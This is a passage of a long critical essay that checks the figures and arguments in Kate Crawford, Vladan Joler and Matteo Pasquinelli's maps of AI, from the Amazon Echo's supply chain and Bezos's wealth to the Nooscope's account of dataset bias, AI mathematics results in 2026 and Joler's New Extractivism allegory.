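The income scale at the left of the map runs from $0 to $16,200 a month. An underground miner in the Congo and a waste worker in India are near the bottom, and American chief executives and machine-learning engineers are near the top. The scale also includes "Unpaid User Labour".

The scale quickly makes the important point that people whose work goes into the same kind of product live in completely different economies. But it mixes jobs at named companies with national averages for whole occupations, such as geoscientists and rail workers, and some entries, including a Facebook content moderator in the Philippines, have no obvious connection with the Echo.

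Bezos isn't on the scale, but Crawford and Joler compare him with a miner in the essay. They write that he made an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018. Amnesty International found that cobalt miners in the Congo, some as young as seven, earned the equivalent of a dollar a day. At that rate, a child would have to work for more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos made in one day.

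The division is correct. Someone earning a dollar a day, with no days off, would need about 753,000 years to earn $275 million. If the map's scale were a metre tall, Bezos's $275 million a day would be about 500 kilometres above it.

The problem is the $275 million figure, which comes from the magazine Money (2018). According to the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, Bezos's net worth rose from $99 billion on January 1 to $132 billion on May 1, mostly because of his Amazon shares. Money divided the $33 billion increase by 120 days. That is four months rather than five, a minor error. More importantly, the comparison sets the miner's wage of a dollar against a rise in the market value of shares that Bezos already owned. If the share price fell over a few months, the same method would give him a negative income.

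Comparing wages with wages doesn't give a sensible answer either. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Bezos's salary was $81,840 in 2017, and that his total pay was $1.68 million because Amazon also paid $1.6 million for his security. His salary alone came to $224 a day, which a miner could earn in about seven months, and was less than three times the $28,446 earned by Amazon's median employee. These comparisons understate the gap because people who own large companies get rich mainly through their shares, so a fair comparison has to include wealth.

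The comparison would have been more reliable over a longer period. Spread over the 24 years or so since Bezos founded Amazon, his $132 billion comes to about $15 million a day, which is still 41,000 years of a miner's pay. The inequality is enormous on either figure, but the smaller one doesn't depend on a spring when Amazon's share price rose sharply.

People also easily make mistakes when copying figures like these. Fortune (2022) cited a 2019 estimate that Bezos's fortune grew by $8,961,187 a day, then wrote that he made $152,000 a minute, which would be about $219 million a day. That is roughly 24 times the first figure, so the first was almost certainly an hourly figure.

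### Batteries, ships and trees

The essay begins its account of raw materials at the Salar de Uyuni, a huge, lithium-rich salt flat in Bolivia. Lithium is used in rechargeable batteries, as is cobalt, which is mined by the worker in the essay's most famous comparison, with Jeff Bezos. But the Echo plugs into the wall, as Crawford and Joler mention. They add that there is also a mobile battery base, but this was an optional accessory. The lines from the lithium and cobalt mines therefore lead mainly to something that an Echo doesn't need, and the miner probably had nothing to do with most Echos.

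Even with the battery base, the Echo would have used little lithium. By the essay's figures, a smartphone battery contains less than eight grams and a Tesla about seven kilograms. Tin and rare earths are better examples of the materials an Echo needs, because manufacturers use tin to solder circuit boards and rare earths in loudspeakers. Refining a ton of rare earths produces about 75,000 litres of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue. The essay doesn't estimate how much of this waste comes from making one Echo.

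The map's lines to the lithium mines are more accurate for some later Alexa products than for the Echo. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) announced tablets with the latest version of Alexa built in and a rechargeable battery that lasts for up to 20 hours of reading.

The section on shipping includes the claim, from a 2009 article in The Guardian, that one container ship can emit as much pollution as 50 million cars. *Fifty Million To One*, a blog post by the American environmental group NRDC, explains that the article compared a large container ship operating 280 days a year with a car driven 15,000 kilometres a year. The ratio covers only sulphur oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to acid rain. Ships emit so much of them because they burn very dirty fuel, and NRDC noted that fuel 35 times cleaner was already available.

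The ratio is much lower for other pollutants, such as particles. AGU's *Commercial ships spew half as much particulate pollution as world's cars* (2009) reported an estimate, based on direct measurements of ships' emissions, that the world's commercial ships emitted about 900,000 tonnes of particles a year, almost half as much as its cars. NRDC's post gives rough totals of 90,000 cargo ships and 760 million cars. With those numbers, an average ship would emit as much particulate pollution as about 4,000 cars, thousands of times fewer than 50 million. Crawford and Joler wrote "pollution" where their source's comparison supports only "sulphur oxides". They also give a figure for shipping's carbon dioxide emissions two sentences earlier, so a reader could think the ratio covers those too.

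The essay has a bigger mistake in its passage on gutta-percha, a tree latex that Victorian engineers used to insulate undersea telegraph cables. It says that each tree yielded about 300 grams and that a single ton required around 900,000 trees. At 300 grams each, a ton takes about 3,300 trees, so the essay's figure is about 270 times too high, though the destruction of the forests was real. The first transatlantic cable needed 250 tons, or about 830,000 trees, so the 900,000 must be roughly the number for the whole cable.

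A more general problem affects all these numbers. Crawford and Joler write that the resources behind a voice command are many orders of magnitude greater than the effort of flicking a switch. This compares a whole global system with one small act. The same ships, cables and data centres serve a vast number of other devices and customers, and one Echo takes up a tiny part of one container. Calculating the resources used by one command would mean dividing the total among all these uses, and the map has no quantities for doing that. Crawford and Joler admit that a full accounting is almost impossible. Dividing up the total would make the command's share look smaller, but it wouldn't make the mine safer for its workers.

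### Did Amazon profit from Alexa's users?

Crawford and Joler use the word "extractivism" for data as well as minerals, and argue that a very few people at the top of the pyramid control the value of what users provide. Whether data can be extracted like ore is partly a matter of definition, but the available figures suggest that for years Amazon made no money from Alexa.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, based on internal documents, that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars* recounts that people used their Echos more for alarms and free apps than for shopping. A former senior employee worried that Amazon had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer".

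The loss averages nearly $14 million a day over a period that includes the months when Bezos's fortune grew by $275 million a day. The pyramid with the Echo as its largest triangle and Bezos at the top is therefore misleading. His fortune depended on what investors thought of Amazon as a whole, and the Echo belonged to a part of Amazon that was losing money.

Amazon had expected to lose money on the hardware. In *It's no surprise that Amazon has lost billions on its devices*, Bicheno (2024) compares the strategy to Gillette's, which sells razor handles at a loss and charges a premium for blades. In his view, Amazon lost the $25 billion because it "failed to adequately exploit" the people who bought its devices. That is almost the reverse of the essay's claim, though his account of what Amazon hoped to do matches the essay's.

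An Amazon spokeswoman replied that the company had sold hundreds of millions of devices and called this "the best measure of success", according to Xataka On's *The Amazon Echo Is Dying of Success*. If Amazon sold 250 million of them in those five years, which is only a guess, it would have lost $100 on each one, and its shareholders would have subsidized Alexa's users.

The figures cover Kindles and other devices as well as the Echo, and the Journal couldn't determine the losses before 2017 or after 2021, as Operation Gadget's *Amazon-Branded Device Business Losses Estimated in the Billions of Dollars* notes. Other parts of the company may also have benefited, for example if recordings from Echos improved speech software that Amazon sells to other businesses. Outsiders can't check this in the published accounts. In its results for 2025, Amazon (2026) doesn't report devices separately. It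 divides its $80.0 billion operating profit between North America, the rest of the world and its cloud business, AWS, which earned $45.6 billion.

The loss doesn't refute the claim that Amazon takes something from its users. A company can collect people's data and fail to profit from it, just as a mining company can ruin a valley and still go bankrupt. But the loss does count against the stronger claim that this data was already generating enormous wealth. If the recordings had been that valuable, Amazon would have had less reason to worry that customers used the Echo mainly as a timer.

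### Alexa+ in 2025 and 2026

Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa around large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The new version, Alexa+, can order an Uber or buy tickets, and Amazon is working on an AI agent called Moonraker that would carry out several connected tasks from one request. Moonraker's graphics processors would cost more than $100 million for 2026 alone, according to internal documents first reported by Business Insider and described in *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (Bonggolto, 2026). That suggests far more hardware than the 80 processors on the 2018 map.

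The path of a voice command has changed too. Amazon has used models from the AI company Anthropic for Alexa+, so the part of the map that showed only Amazon's own speech service should now include another company. But Anthropic's models are expensive, and internal documents described in The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026) show Amazon sending more requests to its own weaker but cheaper models and using the better ones only when necessary. A new version of the map would also need to show the software that chooses a model for each request.

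This also changes the economics of extraction. With the old Alexa, Crawford and Joler could treat each command mainly as a source of data for Amazon. A long conversation with Alexa+ still provides data, but it also uses costly computing time, so Amazon needs people to buy things. Bonggolto reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said customers use Alexa+ twice as often as the old version and place three times as many orders through it. That is encouraging for Amazon, but Jassy did not give the starting numbers, so the total number of orders may still be small.

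Amazon is still releasing devices, and in October 2026 it introduced five new Alexa products, including a bedside clock and a 16-inch display (Amazon, 2026). On the same day, Quasim (2026) reported that the company was cutting about 250 jobs in its devices division to make it more efficient.

The essay's description of voice data also needs updating. In 2018 the concern was that Amazon kept recordings of commands. Amazon now also sells Bee, a wearable that listens to its owner's conversations and turns them into summaries and to-do lists. When it launched two new models in October 2026, Amazon (2026) said Bee was private because the device processes audio in real time and then deletes the audio. Customers can connect Bee to Alexa+, which will read them their summaries, and to Amazon's shop, which will use the information to personalise their shopping.

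This promise applies to Bee, not to everything people say to Alexa+. Even for Bee, it answers only part of the old criticism. If someone tells a friend over dinner that she is expecting a baby, Amazon can delete the recording and still keep a note about the baby, which is the information a shop would want. The 2018 map shows recordings going into training datasets. For a device like Bee, the more important link would go from the conversation to the summary and then to the shop.

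### Atlas of AI

Crawford extended the argument from one device to the whole industry in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021). *Mining More Than Data* (Parsons, 2021) summarises the Computer History Museum's online conversation about the book. Crawford mainly argues that AI is an extractive industry that depends on minerals, energy, human work and data, even though companies make it look like magic.

The book covers employers' use of AI on their own staff in more detail than the Echo essay. Crawford thinks the debate about robots replacing people has distracted from people being treated like robots. Employers can now count the emails their workers send and the meetings they attend, recognise their faces on workplace cameras and use wellness statistics to guess at their health. She also discusses what the writer Astra Taylor calls "fauxtomation", in which people do work that a company presents as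 automatic. One example is an "AI" personal assistant from a company called x.ai (not Elon Musk's later company), which relied on people doing exhausting tasks for a few cents each. Hidden labour of this kind still matters in making training data, but it explains little about how Alexa+ answers a question in 2026.

The book's treatment of minerals has the same weakness as the essay's. Crawford warned that the world could run out of lithium as early as 2040 if consumption habits don't change. The forecast depends on how much lithium people use and how much more mining companies find and dig up. It also has little to do with AI in particular, since most of the lithium goes into things like cars and phones, which would need batteries even without AI.

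Crawford acknowledged that her atlas wasn't comprehensive. "We need many atlases," she said, including some that look closely at single towns. A study of one town would help with the main difficulty in the Echo map, because it can establish who works at a particular mine and who buys the ore.

Her work on training datasets comes closest to this. With the artist Trevor Paglen, Crawford spent two years going through hundreds of datasets, including ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled pictures. They found racist and misogynistic categories for people, and others that made no sense. Here the evidence was the dataset itself, which anyone could open and check. About 660,000 images have since disappeared from ImageNet, including many in the categories that Crawford had criticised. She wasn't entirely pleased, because systems trained on the old pictures were still in use, and the removal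 had made it harder to find out why those systems made mistakes.

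## The Nooscope (2020): a diagram of machine learning and its errors

The Echo map includes the neural networks that interpret speech, but it doesn't show how a network learns. *Nooscope* (Joler and Pasquinelli, 2020) is a diagram of that process. It shows how information moves from the world into a dataset, through the training of a model and back into the world, and it marks where errors can enter. Joler and Matteo Pasquinelli, then a professor of media philosophy in Karlsruhe, released the diagram on May 1, 2020, with an essay, *The Nooscope Manifested*, in which they call it a manifesto of "AI dissidents".

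Most of the diagram shows steps in a technical process, which makes it easier to check than the Echo's supply chain. Anyone can download and run the model in the essay's main example. The essay's larger claims, about what such systems can never do and where their intelligence comes from, are harder to test, but AI results from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to both.

### A telescope for data

The name "Nooscope" combines Greek words for knowledge and for looking. *The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2021), a slightly revised version of the essay, takes the idea from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wrote in 1677 that a numerical language for concepts would strengthen the mind far more than telescopes and microscopes strengthen the eyes. Pasquinelli and Joler consider machine learning such an instrument because it finds patterns in more data than a person could read.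 But they also think it has flaws, as every lens does, and they examine what it distorts.

In their analogy, the training dataset is the object under observation, the learning algorithm is the instrument, and the model, the set of numerical parameters that training produces, is the resulting picture. They also describe the model as a lens that spreads the compressed data back onto the world. The model can be both. A model trained on photographs of beagles is a summary of what those photographs had in common, and someone who uses it to identify a new dog is looking at the dog through that summary.

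The comparison with a telescope also fails here, because engineers build a model from observed data, while a telescope's lens is made independently of what astronomers observe. A mistake in the data therefore becomes a flaw in the model and affects everything people later use it to examine.

Pasquinelli and Joler pictured AI as an instrument to counter talk of "alien" or superhuman minds. If AI is an instrument, people built it and chose what to point it at, and others can ask them about those choices.

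### From a photograph to a prediction

The diagram has the main components of machine learning in the centre, human biases and interventions on the left, and technical biases and limits on the right. Drawings of lenses mark the places where information is compressed or distorted.

The essay divides the making of a dataset into four steps: production, capture, formatting and labelling. Suppose a man takes his beagle to the park. The walk is production, because it is an event that can become information. In capture, he photographs the dog and his camera turns light into numbers. In formatting, someone adds the picture to a collection and crops it to the same size as the others. In labelling, a worker looks at the picture and chooses "beagle" from a list.

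People make decisions at each step, and the man in the park may know nothing about the later ones. In 2019 the artist Adam Harvey revealed that face recognition datasets contained personal photographs of people who had never agreed to be included. Stanford, Duke and Microsoft then withdrew their datasets.

During training, the algorithm shows the model a picture and compares the model's answer with the label. It then works out how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and moves the parameter the other way:

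new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the error

If a parameter is 0.50, the learning rate is 0.01 and the slope is 3, the new value is 0.47. The algorithm repeats this for millions of parameters and many pictures. If the model fits its training pictures too loosely, it can't tell a beagle from a cushion. If it fits them too closely, it recognises the beagles in them but misses others, which engineers call overfitting.

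The finished model can classify, which the diagram labels pattern recognition, or predict, which it labels pattern generation. For example, police can use a model to assign a face from a security camera to a category, and someone can give a model part of a picture or sentence to complete.

The essay describes generation as running a network backwards, from its small output layer to its large input layer. One early image generator worked roughly this way, but today's language models run forwards and produce text one piece at a time. The diagram also divides the human side from the technical side a little too neatly. Engineers set some technical values by hand, such as the number of layers in a network, so a limit on the technical side, at the right of the diagram, may be somebody's decision.

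### Three kinds of bias

Pasquinelli and Joler distinguish three sources of bias. Historical bias exists in society before anybody collects data. Dataset bias enters when people select and label examples. The learning process then adds algorithmic bias by amplifying the other two.

In a country where seven in ten surgeons are men, a perfectly representative set of photographs would reproduce this historical bias. If the collectors instead use a stock-photo website where nine in ten pictures of surgeons show men, they add dataset bias. If a model trained on those pictures can't tell the sex of surgeons in masks and gowns, and always chooses the likelier answer, it will label all of them as men, which increases the bias further even though nobody mislabelled anything.

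The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better photographs would bring the nine down to seven, but they wouldn't increase the number of women who are surgeons. The scheme is fairly conventional. The US standards agency NIST uses similar categories, which it calls systemic, statistical and human bias, and the essay cites longer lists by computer scientists.

The essay's example is ImageNet, the picture collection in which Crawford and Paglen found insulting categories for people. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began it in 2006. Her team downloaded millions of pictures from sites such as Flickr, took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk a few cents per task to match pictures to categories. One of the categories was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". No photograph can show that somebody is a failure, so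 workers filling this category could only judge by appearance.

DeepDream, a program by Alexander Mordvintsev at Google, shows how the choice of training pictures affects a model. It kept the parameters of a trained network fixed and changed the input picture, strengthening whatever the network seemed to recognise. Dog eyes and bird feathers appeared everywhere because ImageNet, the training set, has so many breeds of dog and species of bird. The network produced dumbbells with an arm attached, apparently because it had learned that the arm was part of the dumbbell. This is good evidence for dataset bias because anyone can see the error in the output and guess which photographs caused it.

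### 150 gigabytes into 92 megabytes

Pasquinelli and Joler blame algorithmic bias mainly on compression. Their example is Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google designed. They write that ImageNet's 14 million images take up about 150 gigabytes, while the model takes up 92 megabytes. They say this ratio partly describes how much the model distorts its information.

The division gives about 1,600 to 1, but that ratio doesn't apply to the 14 million images. Keras' *InceptionV3*, the documentation for a widely used version of the model, lists 1,000 output classes. The subset of ImageNet used in an annual competition also has 1,000 classes and, according to ImageNet, 1,281,167 training images. The training archive listed as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues' *ImageNet LSVRC 2012 Training Set (Object Detection)* is 147.9 gigabytes, so the essay's 150 gigabytes must be the size of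 the subset. The archive of the complete collection, Deng, Dong and colleagues' *Imagenet Full (Fall 2011 release)* (2011), is 1.31 terabytes, which would make the ratio about 14,000 to 1.

The mix-up is easy to make. git-disl's *The IMAGENET dataset*, a guide to the collection, also lists 150 gigabytes next to 14,197,122 images. But it affects the account of the model's errors as well as the arithmetic. The category "failure, loser" belongs to the full collection, whereas the 1,000 classes are nearly all animals, plants and objects, with a few exceptions such as "scuba diver". This version of Inception v3 could mistake a dumbbell for part of an arm, but it had no "failure, loser" category with which to label a person.

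The 1,600 to 1 does show that the model can't keep copies of all its pictures. It has about 72 bytes for each one, less than a line of text. But it doesn't show how badly the model distorts them. The table that Pasquinelli and Joler used for the size of Inception v3, from Keras, lists other models for the same task:

| Model | File size | Ratio of training images to model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
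| VGG16 | 528 MB | 280 to 1 | 71.3% |
| Inception v3 | 92 MB | 1,600 to 1 | 77.9% |
| EfficientNetB1 | 31 MB | 4,800 to 1 | 79.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 14 MB | 10,600 to 1 | 71.3% |

VGG16 is almost 38 times the size of MobileNetV2 but no more accurate. EfficientNetB1 compresses the data three times as much as Inception v3 and makes fewer mistakes. Within one family of models, larger versions usually do better, but the compression ratio is a poor guide to accuracy when models have different designs.

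File size also depends only on how many parameters a model has and how many bytes each one takes. An untrained Inception v3 with random parameters takes up the same 92 megabytes as the trained one, so it has the same ratio of 1,600 to 1.

The comparison also includes information the model is supposed to discard, such as the grass around a beagle. Choosing one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so all 1.28 million labels the model has to learn would fit into 1.6 megabytes. The model is nearly 60 times larger than that. A more important question is whether it also discards things that matter, such as the faces of people who are rare in the data. File size doesn't show this, so someone has to count the model's mistakes for each group.

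### The undetection of the new

Pasquinelli and Joler argue that compression causes "the undetection of the new", a more basic limit than bias. They describe a trained model as a compressed summary of past data, which recognises things by fitting them into patterns from that data. When something appears for the first time, no pattern exists for it, so the model misses it or assigns it to an old category. Their example is a self-driving car that meets an unusual obstacle, which might be a pedestrian or a plastic bag.

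The essay then extends the argument from recognition to creation. A model generates a picture the same way it predicts a trend, by continuing patterns it has learned, so its output stays within the boundaries of its training data. The diagram labels the result "Regeneration of the old", and the essay describes machine learning as automating a dictatorship of the past over the present.

The argument works well for classifiers like Inception v3. The basic model has to divide its confidence among 1,000 labels, none of which is for unfamiliar things, though engineers can add an alarm for such inputs. Researchers have also made a turtle figurine that looks harmless to people but that a neural network classifies as a rifle.

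The step from recognition to creation is much weaker. That a model learned from past data doesn't mean everything it makes is already in that data, just as a writer who learned from old books can still write a new one. The conclusion also conflicts with an earlier passage in the essay, where Pasquinelli and Joler write that "intelligence" in machine learning means extending a function beyond the known data, though with a high risk of error.

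The telescope comparison doesn't help them either. Galileo used his telescope to find moons around Jupiter that nobody had seen before.

### AI mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim because experts can say fairly precisely which results are new. The early cases were ambiguous. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described GPT-5 suggesting a useful function for a proof about quantum computing. He would have called the idea clever from a student, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen something similar in its training data.

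In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the proof's mathematical tools were not new, though their use on this problem seemed to be. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. This fits a mild version of the thesis, in which a model recombines old material. But most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so a model that simply repeated the past would have tried to prove it.

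The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, is much harder to fit into the thesis. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about equations for the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. On a clock with five hours, for example, x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and x − z = 1 can't all be true, because the first two force x − z to be 2. The conjecture says that, on a large enough clock, even if some choice of numbers satisfies 99 per cent of the equations in a huge system, finding a choice that satisfies just 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

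Mathematicians prove something like this by translating a problem known to be hard into equations of the right form. The translation uses a code, which spreads an answer over many positions so that a few random checks will expose a false one. Earlier attempts used the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck.

The OpenAI model found another code. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, sent her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that she called it "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and "some alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help.

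After weeks of studying the proof with Khot and others, Moshkovitz could explain more precisely how the code relates to earlier ones. In the abstract of her talk, quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she describes the main innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". The new code therefore builds on an earlier one, but it gets around the limits of both older codes. Experts who had spent years on the problem hadn't found this construction.

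The strong form of "the undetection of the new" is false, because a machine-learning system produced a construction that was new to the people who knew the subject best. A defender of the thesis could reply that the training data included the rules of algebra and the Hadamard code, so the proof still lies within the data's logical boundaries. But in that sense, every theorem people have proved lies within what they had learned, so the limit no longer distinguishes machines from mathematicians.

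Pasquinelli and Joler's claim covered machine learning in general, so a clear exception in mathematics is enough to disprove it. The exception doesn't show how good a model is at the essay's other examples, such as a new metaphor or joke, where no proof can settle the matter.

Pasquinelli and Joler's criticism of the word "alien" is more convincing. Moshkovitz used the word on the first night, when she was struggling with an unreadable paper, but a few weeks later she could explain to other specialists where the new code fitted in and why it worked.

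### What reinforcement learning and proof checkers add

The diagram shows a model learning from a dataset that people have already collected. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, a program scores the results, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model has often already been trained on a large collection of human text, but it also learns from its own attempts, including ones that no person has ever made.

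The diagram has labels for evaluation and a testing environment, but none for reward or search. This was already a gap in 2020, because three years earlier DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without using any human games. A program that makes its own examples is not limited to what it could learn from a past dataset.

An automatic checker helps in a different way, by rejecting a model's wrong answers. In the programming language Lean, for example, a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof. If a model suggests 1,000 proofs and 999 are wrong, the checker can reject those and keep the good one, so even an unreliable model can produce a reliable result. Pasquinelli and Joler were right that extending patterns beyond known data is risky, but the risk matters much less when a checker can catch the errors.

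The Unique Games proof has a Lean version, but some other papers in OpenAI's release had none. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks which groups of results had one and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three papers and patched 14 the day after the release because of an error with a plus or minus sign.

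Lean also changes part of the argument about black boxes. Pasquinelli and Joler complain that AI models, unlike climate models, are closed to debate. Outsiders couldn't inspect OpenAI's model because it was unreleased, but they could still check its proof line by line. That may be enough for a mathematical result, since a proof is valid or invalid regardless of what produced it.

No program can check a bank's decision to refuse a loan the way Lean checks a proof, because no program can establish whether an applicant would have repaid money she never received. In such cases people have to choose a score, perhaps the judgement of human raters or the record of past loans, and that score reintroduces the historical and dataset biases shown on the left of the Nooscope. An updated diagram would therefore need a loop from the model's attempts to a checker and back, with a note of who chose the checker.

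Researchers found that networks trained on unbalanced collections of medical scans could add signs of cancer to pictures of healthy tissue. A patient can't tell from the picture that the tumour came from the dataset. The essay's warning that such systems blur discovery and invention still applies here, as does its point about confusing correlation with cause.

### Pasquinelli's labour theory of AI

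The diagram labels the people who prepare and check data as "ghost workers". But Pasquinelli and Joler's theory of labour extends well beyond people paid for such tasks. They argue that all training data records human skills and activities. Pictures of roads, for example, contain the visual work that drivers do. In their view, AI originates in the division of labour, extracts the intelligence in that labour and puts it into a machine, mainly to automate the labour.

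In his book *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Pasquinelli turned this into a history of AI. He argues that the designers of intelligent machines have modelled them more on the organisation of work than on the brain. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, is one of his main cases. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had organised the calculation of mathematical tables like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them into simple steps, and dozens of people only added and subtracted. Babbage saw that a machine could do the adding and subtracting.

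This case supports the theory well, because the division of labour clearly came first and the machine took over an existing job. Neural networks fit the theory less easily, because the first ones came from attempts to describe nerve cells mathematically. The essay itself traces them to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and then to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, which learned to recognise simple letters with a grid of 400 light sensors. Pasquinelli and Joler can answer that recognising things is also work, which guards and supervisors do for a living. That is true of what the networks do, but it doesn't show that their design came from the workplace.

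The theory is also hard to test because Pasquinelli and Joler count social, cultural and scientific activity as labour. They treat even a list of temperatures as a product of labour, since somebody had to plan the measurements. If everything people do counts as labour, then all data about people will come from labour.

The Nooscope carelessly claims that a network that makes mistakes in 1 per cent of images could replace roughly 99 per cent of routine visual work, such as airport security. At an airport that screens 50,000 bags a day, the network would give 500 wrong answers a day, and somebody would have to find them. The error rate also measures only how well the network classifies images, whereas a guard's job includes opening bags and talking to their owners.

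The Unique Games proof is a fairer test of the theory. The model depended on human labour, including Khot's conjecture and decades of papers about codes. But if AI extracts intelligence from workers and transfers it to a machine, some worker must have had it first. No mathematician had the new code, so the model can't have taken it from one.

With the proof, much of the human work came after the machine's. In 2020 Pasquinelli and Joler wrote that an artwork attributed to AI always hides a human operator. OpenAI said most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The operator's part was small, but experts like Moshkovitz then spent weeks working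 out what the model had done.

The part of the theory about AI's purpose looks stronger than it did in 2020, because even mathematicians doing some of the least routine work there is have had to race AI to publish. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how the MIT mathematician Dor Minzer heard in September that OpenAI might be about to announce a proof. Minzer had spent seven years on related problems. Huxiu reports that he and two doctoral students put a 95-page paper online within three days, noting that it was mathematically complete but not yet in the state they wanted. Their theorem was weaker than OpenAI's.

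## New Extractivism (2020): allegory, and whether data can be extracted

Joler and Pasquinelli subtitled their Nooscope essay *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument of Knowledge Extractivism*. Later in 2020, Joler devoted a map to extractivism, *New Extractivism* (Joler, 2020). Digital Earth commissioned it for the publication *Vertical Atlas*. The map follows an imaginary internet user who falls into a black hole, lands in a cave and turns out to be working in a factory the size of the planet.

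The map has 33 numbered images, each with a short note that explains the idea and usually names the writer it came from. A 17-minute video takes viewers through the story. Fech (2023), who saw the work in Warsaw, writes in *What's the "New" in "New Extractivism"?* that she found the drawing overwhelming until she looked at the notes and the video.

In a 2023 interview with the Dutch organisation PublicSpaces, Joler called New Extractivism the weirdest map he had made. Most of his maps show infrastructure, but this one shows theories, mainly from philosophy and media studies, and he described it as "basically a collection of footnotes". A line on it often means that one idea leads to the next, and rarely that one company paid or supplied another. Anyone who wants to check the map therefore first has to turn its images into factual claims.

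### A black hole, a cave and a divided self

Joler borrows from the French artist Louise Drulhe the idea that platforms have gravity. A platform's mass is its users and content, so large platforms like Google and Facebook keep attracting more of both. Loneliness, job insecurity and the fear of missing out add to the pull. In the allegory, the user swims against a current that gets stronger without her noticing, and crosses the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. On the map, this is the point where leaving the platform would do her too much social and economic harm.

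The factual claim is that leaving gets harder as a platform grows, until it is practically impossible. People who leave a big social network do lose touch with everyone who stays. But Myspace was once much bigger than Facebook, and its size didn't stop people from moving. When someone's friends start to leave, she has less reason to stay, so a platform can also shrink quickly. How much people lose by leaving also varies a lot. A wedding photographer who finds her clients on Instagram has much more to lose than a retired teacher. Joler partly acknowledges this when he writes that opting out is a privilege for people who can afford it.

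At the bottom of the black hole, Joler places Plato's cave, where chained prisoners mistake shadows on a wall for real things. Plato's prisoners all watch the same shadows, but Joler gives each user a separate cave and a show that algorithms choose for that person. The user's reactions cast a "digital shadow" on the opposite wall, where sensors record it. Millions of these caves surround a central tower, like the cells in the panopticon, a prison the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 1780s so that one guard could watch every inmate. Joler calls the combination the "Platopticon".

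In the allegory, one system chooses what people see and records how they react, which is a fair description of a personalised feed. If a man watches a whole video about sourdough, the platform records this and shows him another. The separate caves are less accurate, because much of what appears on the wall comes from people in other caves. The prison is also an odd fit, because Bentham wanted inmates to behave better knowing that somebody might be watching, whereas a platform gets more useful data if its users forget they are being watched.

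The tower sends its records to a data bank, where the user becomes a "dividual", the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's word for a person whom institutions treat as divisible data. In Joler's account, the system takes many separate measurements instead of reading someone's browsing history as the story of a life. It then places the user among people with similar measurements, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Even with just two dimensions, such as how often people are online at 4 a.m. and how often they search for nappies, new parents would form a cluster.

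In *Extractivisme (le nouvel)* (Joler, 2023), a French translation of the notes, Joler writes that nobody keeps the whole portrait in one place. Companies and governments hold pieces of it in hundreds of data centres and exchange them, partly through data brokers. This is plausible, and Facebook's engineers couldn't say what was in 55 of their own subsystems. Joler's further claim that these thousands of independent collectors form a single functioning whole is doubtful, because Google's profile of a user is worth more to Google if its rivals don't have it. The legal scholar Arun (2025) points out in *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech* that contracts and trade secrets let companies keep exclusive control of the data they gather.

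### Why Joler calls the map semi-coherent

Biennale Warszawa, which exhibited New Extractivism in 2022, published Joler's description of it as "one big messy assemblage" of ideas in a "semi-coherent picture". Joler combines other people's theories as an assemblage artist combines found objects. He presents most of them as allegories, pictures with a hidden meaning that is usually moral or political. The allegories are nested, with the cave at the bottom of the black hole and a factory floor in the cave.

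"Semi-coherent" is accurate, because the theories don't fit together well. Joler follows Fuchs in counting scrolling and liking as work. He also adopts "behavioural surplus", Shoshana Zuboff's term for data that companies make from people's behaviour, and concludes that even breathing and sleeping can be labour if a sensor records them. He counts the work of the prehistoric plants that became coal, and suggests that the formation of the chemical elements could be the labour of the universe. These ideas may make someone look at a phone differently. But they broaden "labour" even more than the Nooscope essay did, so calling Facebook's users workers no longer shows that the company owes them anything.

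Joler uses "extractivism" to describe what companies are doing, so it is fair to ask whether data can be extracted, even though it would be unfair to check an allegory as strictly as a map of undersea cables.

### What a mine takes and what a platform takes

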